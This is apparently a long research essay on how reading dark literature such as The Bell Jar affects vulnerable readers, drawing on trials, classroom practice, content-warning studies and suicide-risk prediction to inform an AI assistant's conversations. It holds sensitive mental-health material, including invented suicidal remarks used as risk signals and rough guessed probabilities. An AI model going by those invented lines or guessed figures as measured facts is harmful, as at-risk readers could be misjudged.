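This is good evidence against a large harmful effect, at least over a few weeks. It does not show that the memoir helped anyone, because readers of a book about consciousness also improved. Both books might have helped, perhaps because both proceed by question and answer. Or the women might have improved without reading anything, since many were actively recovering. The trial had no group that only filled in the questionnaires, and the researchers recommend including one next time.

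The trial could also have missed a smaller harm. The rule would have allowed a difference half as large as the threshold, and 64 people are too few to detect modest differences reliably. The team recruited 181 women, and most of those who dropped out did so before they started reading, often, it seems, because they lacked time. The trial also excluded women who were dangerously underweight, who might have been the most vulnerable. Troscianko was also testing her own book, although she left the statistics to a colleague and did not tell participants that she was the author.

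The result doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because most books about eating disorders contain far more about illness than about recovery, while Troscianko wrote hers specifically to reduce harm. Her treatment of the ill person's thinking may be the most interesting part for an assistant. She presents that thinking in detail and always responds to it. An assistant could do the same when discussing Esther's despair, though the trial can't show that this feature made the memoir safe. Some readers also found the dialogue confusing.

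### Does it help to talk about the book?

The questions participants answered during the trial may also have mattered. At six points in the text, they reported how their day was going, how they felt about their illness or recovery, and how they had found the latest part of the book. The researchers had intended the questions only to collect data, but some women used them to think through their own situation. One who read the memoir compared the experience to "performing therapy on myself".

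Earlier research gives some support to the idea that reflection matters. *Five studies evaluating the impact on mental health and mood* (Carney and Robertson, 2022) examined the effects of remembering fiction, receiving it on prescription and discussing it. Two of the studies used posts from Reddit and Twitter. Exposure to fiction alone had no immediate effect on well-being, and Carney and Robertson concluded that fiction can improve mood only after people have had a chance to reflect on what they read.

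The experiment closest to an assistant's situation tested comments written in the margins of novels. In *Experimenting with fiction*, Riestra-Camacho describes how 65 young women, none with an active diagnosis of an eating disorder, read two novels by Miranda Kenneally about teenage athletes. They were randomly assigned to read the novels either as published or with pop-up messages that drew attention to healthy behaviour in the story. When a character rested from exercise, for instance, a message might suggest that the reader do so too.

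Riestra-Camacho expected both groups to become less vulnerable to eating disorders, with a larger improvement among readers who had the guide. The results were less clear:

- **Beliefs about gender and the body:** Readers with the guide became less likely to agree with stereotypes such as the idea that being thin is feminine. This was the only statistically significant result.
- **Her own questionnaire as a whole:** Scores improved slightly with the guide and got slightly worse without it. Neither change was significant.
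- **EAT-26, a standard test of vulnerability:** Scores got slightly worse in both groups, and more so without the guide. These changes were not significant either.

The significant result concerned one of about a dozen variables on her questionnaire. Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this could easily be one. The trends mostly favour the guide, but they are too weak to show that it protected anyone or that the novels do harm when people read them alone.

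The interviews were also mixed. Some women who had used the guide said they felt more relaxed about food and exercise, which nobody in the other group reported, but the guide irritated some readers. Of the 49 women interviewed, 22 said the novels had made them exercise or seriously consider it, and *Young adult sports fiction and eating disorders with Rocío Riestra-Camacho* notes that they came from both groups. This effect might be good for most people, but it could be risky for someone who already exercises compulsively.

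Riestra-Camacho wrote these margin messages in advance, so they couldn't respond to what a reader thought or felt. An assistant can respond, which might make its comments more useful, but it can also agree with a reader's worst interpretation.

### Trauma and depression

Unlike the survey on eating disorders, a recent trial on trauma suggests that dark literature can help people who are already unwell. In *The effects of trauma and non-trauma literature on relieving PTSD*, Yuan and Li (2025) recruited 105 Chinese university students with mild to moderate symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. For eight weeks, 35 of them read *The Diary of Anne Frank*, 35 read *The Little Prince*, and 35 had no assigned reading. On an 80-point scale, symptoms fell by an average of 11.2 points in the Anne Frank group, 5.3 in the *Little Prince* group and 1.0 in the group with no assigned reading.

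Yuan and Li suggest that the diary worked rather like exposure therapy, in which people face what distresses them in a safe setting. If that is right, a book can help because it deals with painful material. This would only partly support the similarity thesis, though, because a girl hiding from the Nazis and a Chinese student in the 2020s share fear or loss but little else.

The trial is too weak to settle much. It used only one book for each type of literature, so the difference might come from anything that distinguishes those two books, including their length. The students without a book began with much less confidence in their reading than the others, a gap that random assignment should rarely produce, yet Yuan and Li describe the groups as comparable. The central result also contains an error, which may be only a typing error. They report a p-value of 0.02, but their test statistic would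 give a value far below 0.001.

There were few earlier trials to compare it with. *The impact of school-based creative bibliotherapy interventions* reports that Glavin and Montgomery looked for studies of creative bibliotherapy for post-traumatic stress and found none that met their standards. Montgomery and Maunders found eight randomised trials in children, which suggested a small to moderate improvement in behaviour, but this is weak evidence about suicidal thoughts in adults.

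Some of the most relevant work on depression concerns shared reading, which the British charity The Reader developed. A trained leader reads stories and poems aloud to a small group, usually once a week, and the members talk about them as they go. Nobody has to prepare or speak. *Shared reading as an intervention to improve health and well-being in adults* (Järvholm, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies, the largest with 61 participants. Only one used random assignment, and it was about people with dementia.

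In the study of depression, symptoms fell significantly after a year of weekly meetings. But only 8 of the original 18 participants remained to be assessed, and the researchers had no comparison group. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway, and those who felt no better may have been the ones who left.

Another study followed men in a high-security hospital who had experienced psychosis and had a history of self-harm. They met for two hours a week for a year. The researchers analysed the conversation of the four men who came regularly and saw changes from around the sixth month. For example, one became more open to other interpretations of events, and another became more assertive. These men are closer to the at-risk readers who might talk to an assistant than most participants in this research are. But there were only four of them, they were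 also receiving other treatment, and the researchers analysed how they talked rather than whether they self-harmed less.

Shared reading departs from the similarity thesis because the leaders choose texts for their general human interest rather than to match an illness. Some participants with chronic pain preferred literature that had nothing to do with pain. A group can also make it easier to approach a difficult subject because, as *Reading Groups as a Health‐Promoting Intervention in Upper Secondary Schools* points out, people can discuss something sensitive in a story without revealing anything about themselves. An assistant can give a reader the same privacy by talking about Esther for as long as the reader wants to.

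It can't offer the company of other people, though, which participants in several of the studies valued highly. Two studies identified the group leader as a key part of the method, but researchers don't know how much depends on the leader's skill. None of the 15 studies reported harm, but Järvholm and colleagues want future researchers, including some with less of a stake in the method, to look for it.

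### Why choose a sad book?

An unwell person who asks for something bleak may not be trying to get worse. Troscianko's 18 self-triggering readers might suggest otherwise, but research on music shows why that conclusion would be hasty.

In *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (2015), Yael Millgram, Jutta Joormann and colleagues found that clinically depressed people were more likely than others to choose sad music and to look again at sad pictures. They took this as a sign that depressed people may sometimes steer their feelings towards sadness, even when this is likely to keep them unhappy. In *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* (2020), Sunkyung Yoon and colleagues found the same preference and also asked people why they had it. Depressed participants tended to say that sad music was calming or soothing.

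People can choose the same book for different reasons. A depressed reader may want a sad book because cheerful ones seem false, or because the author has put into words something the reader couldn't. Someone else may want it as confirmation that life is hopeless. People don't always know why they like something, though, and a song may soothe its listener in ways that a novel about suicide doesn't.

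An assistant usually can't tell these readers apart by the title they ask about. It can learn more by asking what they get from the book, or how they tend to feel after reading it. "It's the only thing that makes me feel less alone" is a very different answer from "I read it when I want to feel worse," but even the first doesn't show that the reader is safe.

### From eating disorders to suicidal readers

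No study described here measured how reading a dark novel affects suicidal thoughts. The closest evidence is the research on eating disorders, but there are good reasons not to apply it directly.

Troscianko chose to study eating disorders partly because she thought reading might affect them unusually strongly. Our culture praises thinness and self-control, and a story about anorexia can reinforce those ideals. The reader can also act on the story at the next meal by eating less. This affects mood and concentration, which strengthens the illness and changes how the person reads the next book. Suicidal thoughts have no obvious equivalent to this daily cycle. Self-harm may be more similar, since people often do it repeatedly, but none of these studies tested whether reading affects it in the same way.

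Selective reading seems more likely to carry over to depressed readers. A depressed person reading The Bell Jar could easily remember Esther's certainty that nothing will change and forget that things do, or remember the frightening hospital treatment and forget the psychiatrist she comes to trust. An assistant can mention what the reader has left out without pretending the novel is more cheerful than it is. Self-triggering is also plausible among suicidal readers, though nobody has measured how common it is.

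The evidence does not support the similarity thesis as a general rule. Readers with eating disorders said that stories about their own illness mostly made them worse, while a memoir on the same subject did no measurable harm. Students who read about Anne Frank improved more than those who read *The Little Prince*. The trials behind the Papageno effect found slightly fewer suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people who saw stories of others surviving a suicidal crisis. A shared problem does not reliably make a story helpful or harmful. The effect probably depends on how the story treats the problem and on the reader's state at the time.

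An assistant therefore has little reason to recommend *The Bell Jar* to a suicidal reader on the grounds that Esther is suicidal too. If the reader wants a suggestion, the assistant could suggest the kind of fiction they already like, which Troscianko's respondents reported had the best effects on their mood. If the reader has already chosen Plath, the research gives no good reason to talk them out of it unless they say the book is making them worse.

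## How do teachers handle such texts in class?

Pupils usually read *Romeo and Juliet* because it is on the syllabus. The whole class reads it in the same weeks, and the teacher may not know that a pupil has lost a parent to suicide or has thought about suicide themselves. Teachers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have, and some have published their methods.

Many teachers' accounts begin with a death. Stupple (1988), in *Rx for the Suicide Epidemic*, describes teaching *Romeo and Juliet* for more than 15 years without much direct attention to suicide. She changed her approach after a suicide and a suicide attempt among students at her school. PAPYRUS (2022), a British charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, says that school leaders often hesitate to raise the subject until something has happened locally. Most of the advice therefore comes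 from experience, sometimes with a single pupil, and researchers have tested very little of it, with content warnings the main exception.

### Before the first lesson

Katie White, an English teacher in Devon, was about to start teaching *An Inspector Calls*, J. B. Priestley's play about a wealthy family who have all mistreated a young woman who then dies by suicide. As White recounts in Tes' *How I teach* (2014), she learned just before the lesson that a pupil's mother had died by suicide the previous day. The boy was already in her classroom. She made the class revise semicolons for 50 minutes and asked her head of department what to do.

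White then spoke to the boy alone. She outlined the story for him so that nothing would surprise him, and offered to let him go to the library during the lessons instead. He wanted to stay. They agreed that if he needed to leave, he would put up his hand and say he had a music lesson. He came to every lesson and never used the signal. One good outcome can't show that these arrangements helped, but they gave him a choice without making him explain himself in front of the class.

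White happened to hear about the death in time. *Discussing the Suicide in An Inspector Calls*, a guide from the educational organisation Facing History & Ourselves, suggests leaving less to chance by asking the pupils' previous teachers and the school counsellor whether the subject might be difficult for anyone. Pupils also fill in a private card saying how comfortable they feel discussing suicide and whether the teacher should know anything first. The Society for the Prevention of Teen Suicide, an American charity, warns that teachers often can't learn about pupils' histories in advance, so it recommends telling every class at the start of the year that anyone who finds the material upsetting can talk to the teacher and ask for other work.

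Finding other work can be hard. McNemee (2020), in *Dealing with Death in Life and Literature*, describes a pupil in Kansas whose father died by suicide while the class was finishing *Of Mice and Men*, which ends with a man killing his closest friend. She sent the exam home as the school had asked, and realised only in the middle of the next night what the boy had had to write about. Every other major work on the year's list featured death, suicide or murder. She replaced *Julius Caesar* with *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, but then found that it too had scenes about suicide, in which Hermia threatens to kill herself over a broken heart.

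The Society for the Prevention of Teen Suicide suggests that schools consider replacing such texts if there has been a suicide in the school community within the last academic year. It says research has determined that fictional portrayals can raise the risk for vulnerable young people. The evidence on fiction is weaker than that claim implies, but sparing a grieving class is reason enough to replace a text.

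### Teaching the work

Facing History & Ourselves worries that *An Inspector Calls* will teach pupils to blame people for suicide, more than that it will make suicide attractive. Priestley makes the family responsible for Eva's death to show that we are all responsible for one another. A pupil who has lost someone to suicide could conclude that somebody, perhaps the pupil, caused that death too. The organization's guide therefore has teachers explain that the play is an allegory and that Eva's suicide is a literary device. Teachers also say plainly that the reasons for a real suicide are complex and that we can't assume we know them.

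The class then discusses why Priestley made this choice, how well it works and how it might unintentionally harm someone in the audience. White also places the play in the context of 1912, with its class system and no welfare state. These are ordinary questions for an English lesson. The guide advises teachers to discourage personal disclosures in front of the class but be ready to listen in private.

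Students tend to start from Plath's death when they discuss her work. In *Sylvia Plath (1932-1963)*, a set of notes for university teachers, Wagner-Martin says they often treat it as a warning to ambitious women. To counter this, she wants them to return to the text and notice its humour and anger, and she suggests talking about depression as something that also affects men. But students may find the biography hard to put aside. The literature professor Jeffrey Berman quotes one student who felt that Plath's suicide cancelled the trace of hope at the end of *The Bell Jar*. A teacher could answer that Esther is alive when the novel ends and that Plath's death doesn't change what happens to Esther, although this may not console everyone.

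Jeffrey R. Wilson, a Shakespeare scholar who once attempted suicide, wants teachers to be more direct. In *Hamlet Is a Suicide Text*, published by Zócalo Public Square, he proposes using *Hamlet* to explain suicide contagion, the spread of suicidal behaviour from one person to another. He thinks people who understand contagion are less likely to succumb to it, and he offers Hamlet's friend Horatio as an example of someone who resists. The idea is plausible but untested. Wilson also asks whether the play could harm an already vulnerable pupil, and he decided against inviting his teenage niece to *Romeo and Juliet*.

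Other lessons use literature to teach suicide prevention. Michelle Oliver, a school librarian in Missouri, designed one on *Romeo and Juliet* after her 24-year-old son died by suicide. She listed 12 warning signs and found more than 30 passages in the play that showed them. Pupils matched the signs to passages and named the characters who had noticed something was wrong, including the Nurse and Romeo's friend Benvolio. Then Oliver showed them a photograph of her son and told them there are not always signs. Before they left, the pupils saved a crisis line's number in their phones. Several later came to her about their own troubles or a friend's.

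Asking pupils to look for what the characters missed could bring back the blame that Facing History & Ourselves tries to keep out. A bereaved pupil who lists the signs the Nurse overlooked may start listing what was missed at home. Oliver's own story probably reduced that risk, since she was plainly an attentive mother, but few teachers could or should teach the lesson as she did.

### What schools heard after *13 Reasons Why*

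When Netflix released *13 Reasons Why* in 2017, schools could not control whether pupils saw it, and many teenagers watched it alone, several episodes at a time. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *13 Reasons Why* page lists guidance from organisations of school counsellors, social workers and psychologists, and talking points from Netflix.

The National Association of School Psychologists' *13 Reasons Why Netflix Series* (2017) advised that young people with any degree of suicidal ideation should not watch the series. It also advised schools not to recommend the series to anyone else, but encouraged adults to talk with those who had seen it and to take their views seriously. Parents could offer to watch it with their children. Faculty at the Harvard Graduate School of Education also urged adults not to avoid the conversation.

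The psychologists also wanted adults to correct parts of the story. They wrote that the series rightly shows that suicide has no single cause, but that it neglects the treatable mental illness present in most cases. Hannah's school counsellor fails her badly when she asks for help, so pupils needed to hear that real counsellors would consider his behaviour wrong. The handout also rebuts the beliefs that talking about suicide gives people the idea and that people who talk about it won't attempt it.

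This advice is sensible but rests largely on professional judgment. The handout refers to research in general terms, and its only listed reference is a book on school crises. Before the second season, the association published more advice in *Information Regarding the Upcoming Release of 13 Reasons Why, Season 2*, although it had not been able to see the new episodes.

### When an essay may be about its writer

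The National Association of School Psychologists' handout lists a preoccupation with death in conversation, writing or drawing among its warning signs. But pupils who are assigned an essay on *Hamlet* will all write about death, so a teacher can learn almost nothing from the subject alone. A change in the pupil may be more informative. In Tes' *Teenage suicide*, Simon Armson, then chief executive of Samaritans in Britain, says teachers are well placed to notice when someone's behaviour is out of the ordinary.

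If a teacher is worried about a pupil, the handout recommends listening without judgment and asking directly whether the pupil is thinking about suicide. The teacher should never promise secrecy, and should stay with the pupil and take them to the school's mental health professional. If the pupil doesn't want to talk, Samaritans' *Suicide Prevention Tips for Schools*, from an American charity, advises the teacher to leave the offer open, suggest other adults and check in every day. A teacher who is still concerned should go to the guidance team anyway.

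Berman (2001), in *Teaching Students at Risk*, describes a university course he taught on literature and mental illness. A student he calls Chrissy told him that D. M. Thomas's novel *The White Hotel* had given her nightmares. The next time he taught the course, he warned his twelve students that some of the books might put them at risk, and invited them to see him or write about it if that happened. Within a few weeks, two of them reported feeling anxious and depressed while reading *The Bell Jar* and Kate Chopin's *The Awakening*.

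One of them, Justine, wrote that she had come close to attempting suicide the summer before. *The Bell Jar* had made her think about suicide more clearly, and she listed what she and Esther had in common, from their age to their trouble with writing. She also wrote that she had more support than Esther, including from her family. The other, Olivia, felt a depression from her teens returning. When Berman suggested the counselling centre, she said her parents would be furious if they knew she was seeing a therapist. He let her write about her reaction to the novels instead of taking the final exam, though he didn't know whether this would help or hurt her.

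Olivia said the essay helped her see how she differed from the characters as well as how she resembled them. That is encouraging, but nearing the end of the course and having a sympathetic professor may also have helped. Neither she nor Justine could know how they would have felt without the essay. Under the school psychologists' guidance, a pupil who wrote what Justine did would need a direct question and a referral, even if the writing had been therapeutic.

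Berman asked other teachers about this on an email list for literature and psychology. Of the more than twenty people who joined the discussion, eight feared that his question would lead to censorship, and two of those eight suspected that his warning had caused the students' distress. One pointed out that a professor's authority would make the suggestion more powerful. Chrissy had reacted badly without any warning, but a class of twelve is too small to show whether warnings cause distress.

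### Do content warnings work?

Researchers have since tested that suspicion in experiments. A content warning, or trigger warning, tells people that what they are about to see may bring back painful experiences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies. These had more than 7,000 participants in total, according to the same researchers' summary for Heterodox Academy, *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*. The figures below come from the 2022 preprint, as reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

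| What the studies measured | Effect of a warning, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| Understanding the material | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| Distress after the warning but before the material | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |

Only the last result is clearly different from zero. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 62% of the time a randomly chosen person who had seen a warning would be more uneasy while waiting than a randomly chosen person who hadn't. The unease didn't carry over into greater distress at the material. This makes it less likely that Berman's warning caused two weeks of depression, although most of these experiments lasted a single session and none required participants to read two novels.

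The researchers suggest that warnings fail because people don't know what to do with them. In one study, most participants who saw a warning about their own worst experience could not think of any helpful way to cope. Changing the wording of warnings made little difference across the studies.

Nearly all the results included trauma survivors, which answers the objection that the researchers tested only people unlikely to be distressed. But National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by three suicide prevention researchers, points out that the participants were mostly Western adults outside clinical settings, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how a warning affects a suicidal fifteen-year-old.

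*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (Kimble, Koide and Flack, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that used a written passage. The 123 undergraduates received a positive, negative or neutral warning before they read about an assault. Whichever warning they had seen, their distress was highest just after reading and lower 2 and 14 days later. Students with probable post-traumatic stress disorder were more distressed throughout. Since everyone received some kind of warning, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of giving no warning.

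Newer studies confirm that most people view content despite a warning. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week, and nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, typically out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress were no more likely to avoid it.

*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant survey for at-risk readers. Of its 5,294 respondents, 95% had a history of self-harm. About 91% of respondents said they would be likely or very likely to click on a post behind a general warning. If the warning specifically mentioned self-harm, 36% said they would be more likely to click and 35% said less likely.

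An average effect near zero could therefore hide two groups that react in opposite ways. This matters if the people drawn in are the ones most at risk, but the survey can't show whether they are. Its respondents were volunteers, mostly young women, who predicted what they would do about social media posts, and a novel on a reading list may not make people as curious.

### Reasons to give notice anyway

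Many people want content warnings even when they don't expect the warnings to make them feel better. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) surveyed about 200 German students and found that 83% wanted a warning before potentially upsetting material, although 60% thought it would make them more uneasy beforehand. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, Robinson, La Sala and colleagues (2025) found that 67% of the young people who had seen self-harm or suicide-related content wanted content warnings, the most frequently chosen safety feature.

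Students may want notice simply so that they can decide for themselves. White's pupil chose to stay in class after her notice. The meta-analysis would count that as no effect on avoidance, but he still made the decision himself. Giving notice can also show respect. The researchers writing for the National Elf Service mention that some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have strong cultural prohibitions on seeing the names or images of people who have died, and a warning lets them observe these.

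It is less clear that warnings make a teacher seem caring. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 738 American students to receive a trigger warning, a message that the class was a safe space, both or neither before watching a short lecture on trauma. Flinders University's *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (2025) reports that the safe-space message made students more trusting and comfortable, while the warnings may not have helped them feel supported. Berman's notice both warned students what might happen and told them where to find him. Olivia said his availability had comforted her.

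Timing may matter too. Sanson, whose experiments found that warnings made little difference, told Inside Higher Ed that she opposed warnings given right before upsetting material, which she distinguished from a general notice at the start of a course. No notice can cover everything. The first book to give Chrissy nightmares was *The Diary of Anne Frank*, which seemed to help the Chinese students with post-traumatic stress.

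### What an assistant can borrow

A content warning above an answer about Esther Greenwood would do little good, since the reader usually knows the novel already. A warning is more useful before the assistant introduces something new, such as another bleak novel or Plath's own death. The assistant can briefly say what is coming and let the reader decide whether to continue, much as White did.

An assistant can use the literary part of teachers' practice almost unchanged. It can explain that Eva Smith's death serves Priestley's argument, or that Hamlet is a character in a revenge tragedy, and it can correct a myth when one appears in the text or the reader mentions one. It shouldn't attach a prevention lesson to every answer, which would probably annoy people, as some of Riestra-Camacho's margin messages did. It can't change the syllabus, but it can help a pupil write to the teacher to ask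 for a different text.

Other parts of teachers' practice depend on things an assistant usually lacks. It can't ask last year's teacher about the reader or notice that someone who used to joke has gone quiet. Teachers know roughly how old their pupils are, while an assistant may have to guess a reader's age before applying its developer's rules for minors. A teacher can also walk a pupil to the counsellor's office and check in the next day. If a reader tells an assistant about suicidal thoughts, it may not get another chance to follow up, so it needs to help them reach another person during that conversation.

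A teacher with thirty pupils can't spend an hour discussing a single chapter with one of them, especially late at night. An AI assistant can, and it has no reason to discourage personal answers, since no classmates are listening. Some people may also find typing easier than speaking. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 80% of those who answered said they would be more likely to seek or accept help by message or text than through a helpline, though the question wasn't about AI.

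The same privacy could let someone avoid telling anyone else that they are struggling. Olivia missed a class, and when she came to Berman's office he could see that something was wrong. If she had taken her questions about *The Bell Jar* to an assistant instead, she might have had a longer and better conversation about the novel, but nobody would have noticed her absence.

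## How can an assistant tell that a reader is at risk?

The choice of book might seem the most obvious clue, but an interest in dark literature is weak evidence that someone is at risk.

### What the choice of book shows

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose also that 10% of the at-risk users bring up dark books, compared with 2% of everyone else. The 10% and 2% are guesses, because nobody has measured them.

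On these assumptions, 150 at-risk users and 19,970 others would bring up dark books, so about 0.75% of the people who mention them would be at risk. The share is this small because other users far outnumber at-risk users, even though at-risk users are five times as likely to mention such books.

Suppose the reader also gives a second signal, one that is 50 times as common among at-risk readers as among others. If half of the 150 at-risk readers give it and 1% of the others do, that leaves 75 at-risk readers and about 200 others, so the chance that the reader is at risk rises to about 27%.

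Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The odds of being at risk, meaning the number of people at risk divided by the number who are not, start at about 0.0015. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among people at risk than among people who are not. Multiplying 0.0015 by 5 and then by 50 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

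The second signal may be less informative in a conversation about books, because people say despairing things when they discuss despairing novels. If 5% of the harmless readers gave the signal instead of 1%, the chance would be only about 7%.

The starting figure also matters. If it were 5.3%, the share of American adults who have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, a reader who mentions a dark book would have a 22% chance of being at risk. A yearly figure is too high for a single conversation, but the answer clearly depends heavily on what "at risk" means. An interest in Plath is very poor evidence that someone is about to attempt suicide, and somewhat better evidence that they have seriously considered it in the past year.

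### Signals that carry more weight

Some of a reader's remarks are better signs of risk than their choice of book. The table gives invented examples, all of which could be harmless. One is about Gregor Samsa, the salesman in Franz Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* who turns into an insect and whose family is relieved when he dies.

| Signal | Invented line | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the character to oneself | "Esther thinks nothing will ever change. It won't for me either." | The reader is stuck in a job they hate |
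| Feeling like a burden | "Gregor's family were better off without him. Mine would be too." | The reader is joking bitterly after a quarrel |
| Using the text to justify a decision | "Camus asks whether life is worth living, and I've settled on my answer." | The answer is yes, as it was for Camus |
| Farewells | "I'm giving my sister all my Plath. I won't be needing it." | The reader is moving house |
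| A plan | "I've chosen the day. I just want to finish the novel first." | The reader is drafting a line for a character |

A shift from talking about the character to talking about oneself is probably the least conclusive of these signs. Saltz and Leibowicz list increased use of personal pronouns among the linguistic cues of suicide risk, but people who love a novel often talk about themselves when they discuss it.

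Feeling like a burden has a firmer clinical basis. In the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, a desire for suicide can arise when people feel both that they burden others and that they don't belong. Clinicians also ask about this directly, and the screening questions in National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* include whether a child has felt that others would be better off if the child were dead. Many students will write that Gregor's family is better off without him, a reasonable reading of Kafka, but the second sentence of the invented line is worrying.

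The signal about justifying a decision rests more on clinical experience than on research. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, compares suicidal thinking to tunnel vision in an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). The person can see only one solution and has trouble remembering that they have coped before. A reader in this state might think an essay that explores a question has settled it, so someone who is still arguing with Camus is probably at less risk than someone who has stopped.

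Farewells and plans are the most urgent signs. Saltz and Leibowicz place preparatory behaviour near the severe end of the range of risk, just before an attempt, and saying goodbye or giving away treasured things can be preparation. In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 8.5 times as high among people who had reported plans or made threats as among those who hadn't. In studies that didn't specify how far the thoughts had gone, the odds were 3.2 times as high.

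Only four of the studies looked at plans, so the 8.5 figure for them is rough. Two others looked at people who wished to be dead and found odds about 3 times as high. That is close to the figure for unspecified suicidal thoughts, so an assistant shouldn't dismiss a remark about wishing to be dead just because the reader mentions no plan.

A reader's history may matter more than anything in the table. Saltz and Leibowicz describe past suicide attempts and self-harm as the most reliable indicators of future risk, and point out that most AI systems have no access to this history. But readers sometimes reveal it when they talk about books. If a reader says that the hospital chapters of *The Bell Jar* are just as they remember it, that suggests a past psychiatric hospital stay, which a doctor would want to know about.

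Readers may also mention things that protect them, such as a close friend or a treatment that is helping. An assistant can encourage these, but they don't cancel signs of risk. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that someone can have both serious risk factors and strong protection. Justine, for example, had a supportive family and had still come close to an attempt.

Nobody has measured how common any of these remarks are in conversations about literature, among people at risk or anyone else. The likelihood ratio of 50 in the example is therefore a guess, like the other numbers.

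### Why even clinicians predict suicide poorly

Clinicians can't reliably predict who will attempt suicide, even though they can examine their patients and read their records. Even an outright statement of suicidal thoughts is a poor predictor. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, only 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed such thoughts when assessed earlier, and outside psychiatric settings only 22% had. The others may have hidden their thoughts or not had any yet. Of the people who did express suicidal thoughts, only 1.7% died by suicide over an average of about nine years.

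Clinical judgment doesn't seem to do much better. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians failed to identify 69% of the patients who went on to harm themselves.

Researchers often score predictions with a number called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to attempt suicide was rated as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, compared several methods among 1,818 people who came to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems:

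| Basis of the prediction | AUC for attempts within 1 month | AUC for attempts within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers to a questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Questionnaire and health records | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The study only partly supports the conclusion that asking people works better than observing them, because the clinicians had interviewed these patients too. A statistical model combined the results of at least 67 questions and some reaction-time tests, which is hard for a busy doctor to do. The study also took place at a single hospital, and about 40% of the patients did not complete the one-month survey. Nock and colleagues mention earlier research in which patients were often more willing to disclose sensitive things to a computer than to a clinician, which is encouraging for an assistant that asks.

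*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. It found that the algorithms predicted suicide and self-harm no better than traditional risk scales and were too inaccurate to use in deciding who gets treatment.

The main obstacle, as in the example about dark books, is that suicide is rare. Spittal and colleagues calculated how well a warning with a likelihood ratio of 10, about as good as the algorithms they reviewed, would predict suicide and self-harm. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, only 0.1% of the people it flagged would die by suicide. Among patients who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16% harm themselves again within a year, so 66% of those it flagged would do so.

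Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 167 statistical models and identified five that predicted well when tested on new groups of people. They also note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence based its advice against using such models after self-harm partly on a review of only two studies. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data. Most of the models also rely on medical records, which an assistant doesn't usually have.

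An assistant discussing a novel has an easier task than these models because it needs to find out whether the reader is thinking about suicide now, which the reader already knows. It doesn't have to predict whether someone will die in the next year.

### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Researchers have repeatedly tested the common fear that asking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head, and have found no evidence of harm on average.

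Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies in which participants answered questions about suicide or saw material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the drop was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. These figures compare participants before and after, so some might have felt better anyway.

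Studies can deal with that problem by comparing people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues, in *What's the harm in asking?*, combined eight such studies and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress. They still want more good randomised trials before ruling out harm. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm. Shaughnessy (2012), in *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation*, reports that in a randomised trial of family doctors' depressed patients, being asked six questions about suicide did not make patients more likely to feel that life wasn't worth living.

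Children don't seem to be an exception. The National Elf Service describes a study of 192 American children, about ten years old on average, who answered screening questions every week or every month for a year. Those who answered more often were not significantly more likely to report suicidal thoughts. However, the study had no comparison group of children who weren't asked, and most of the participants were white.

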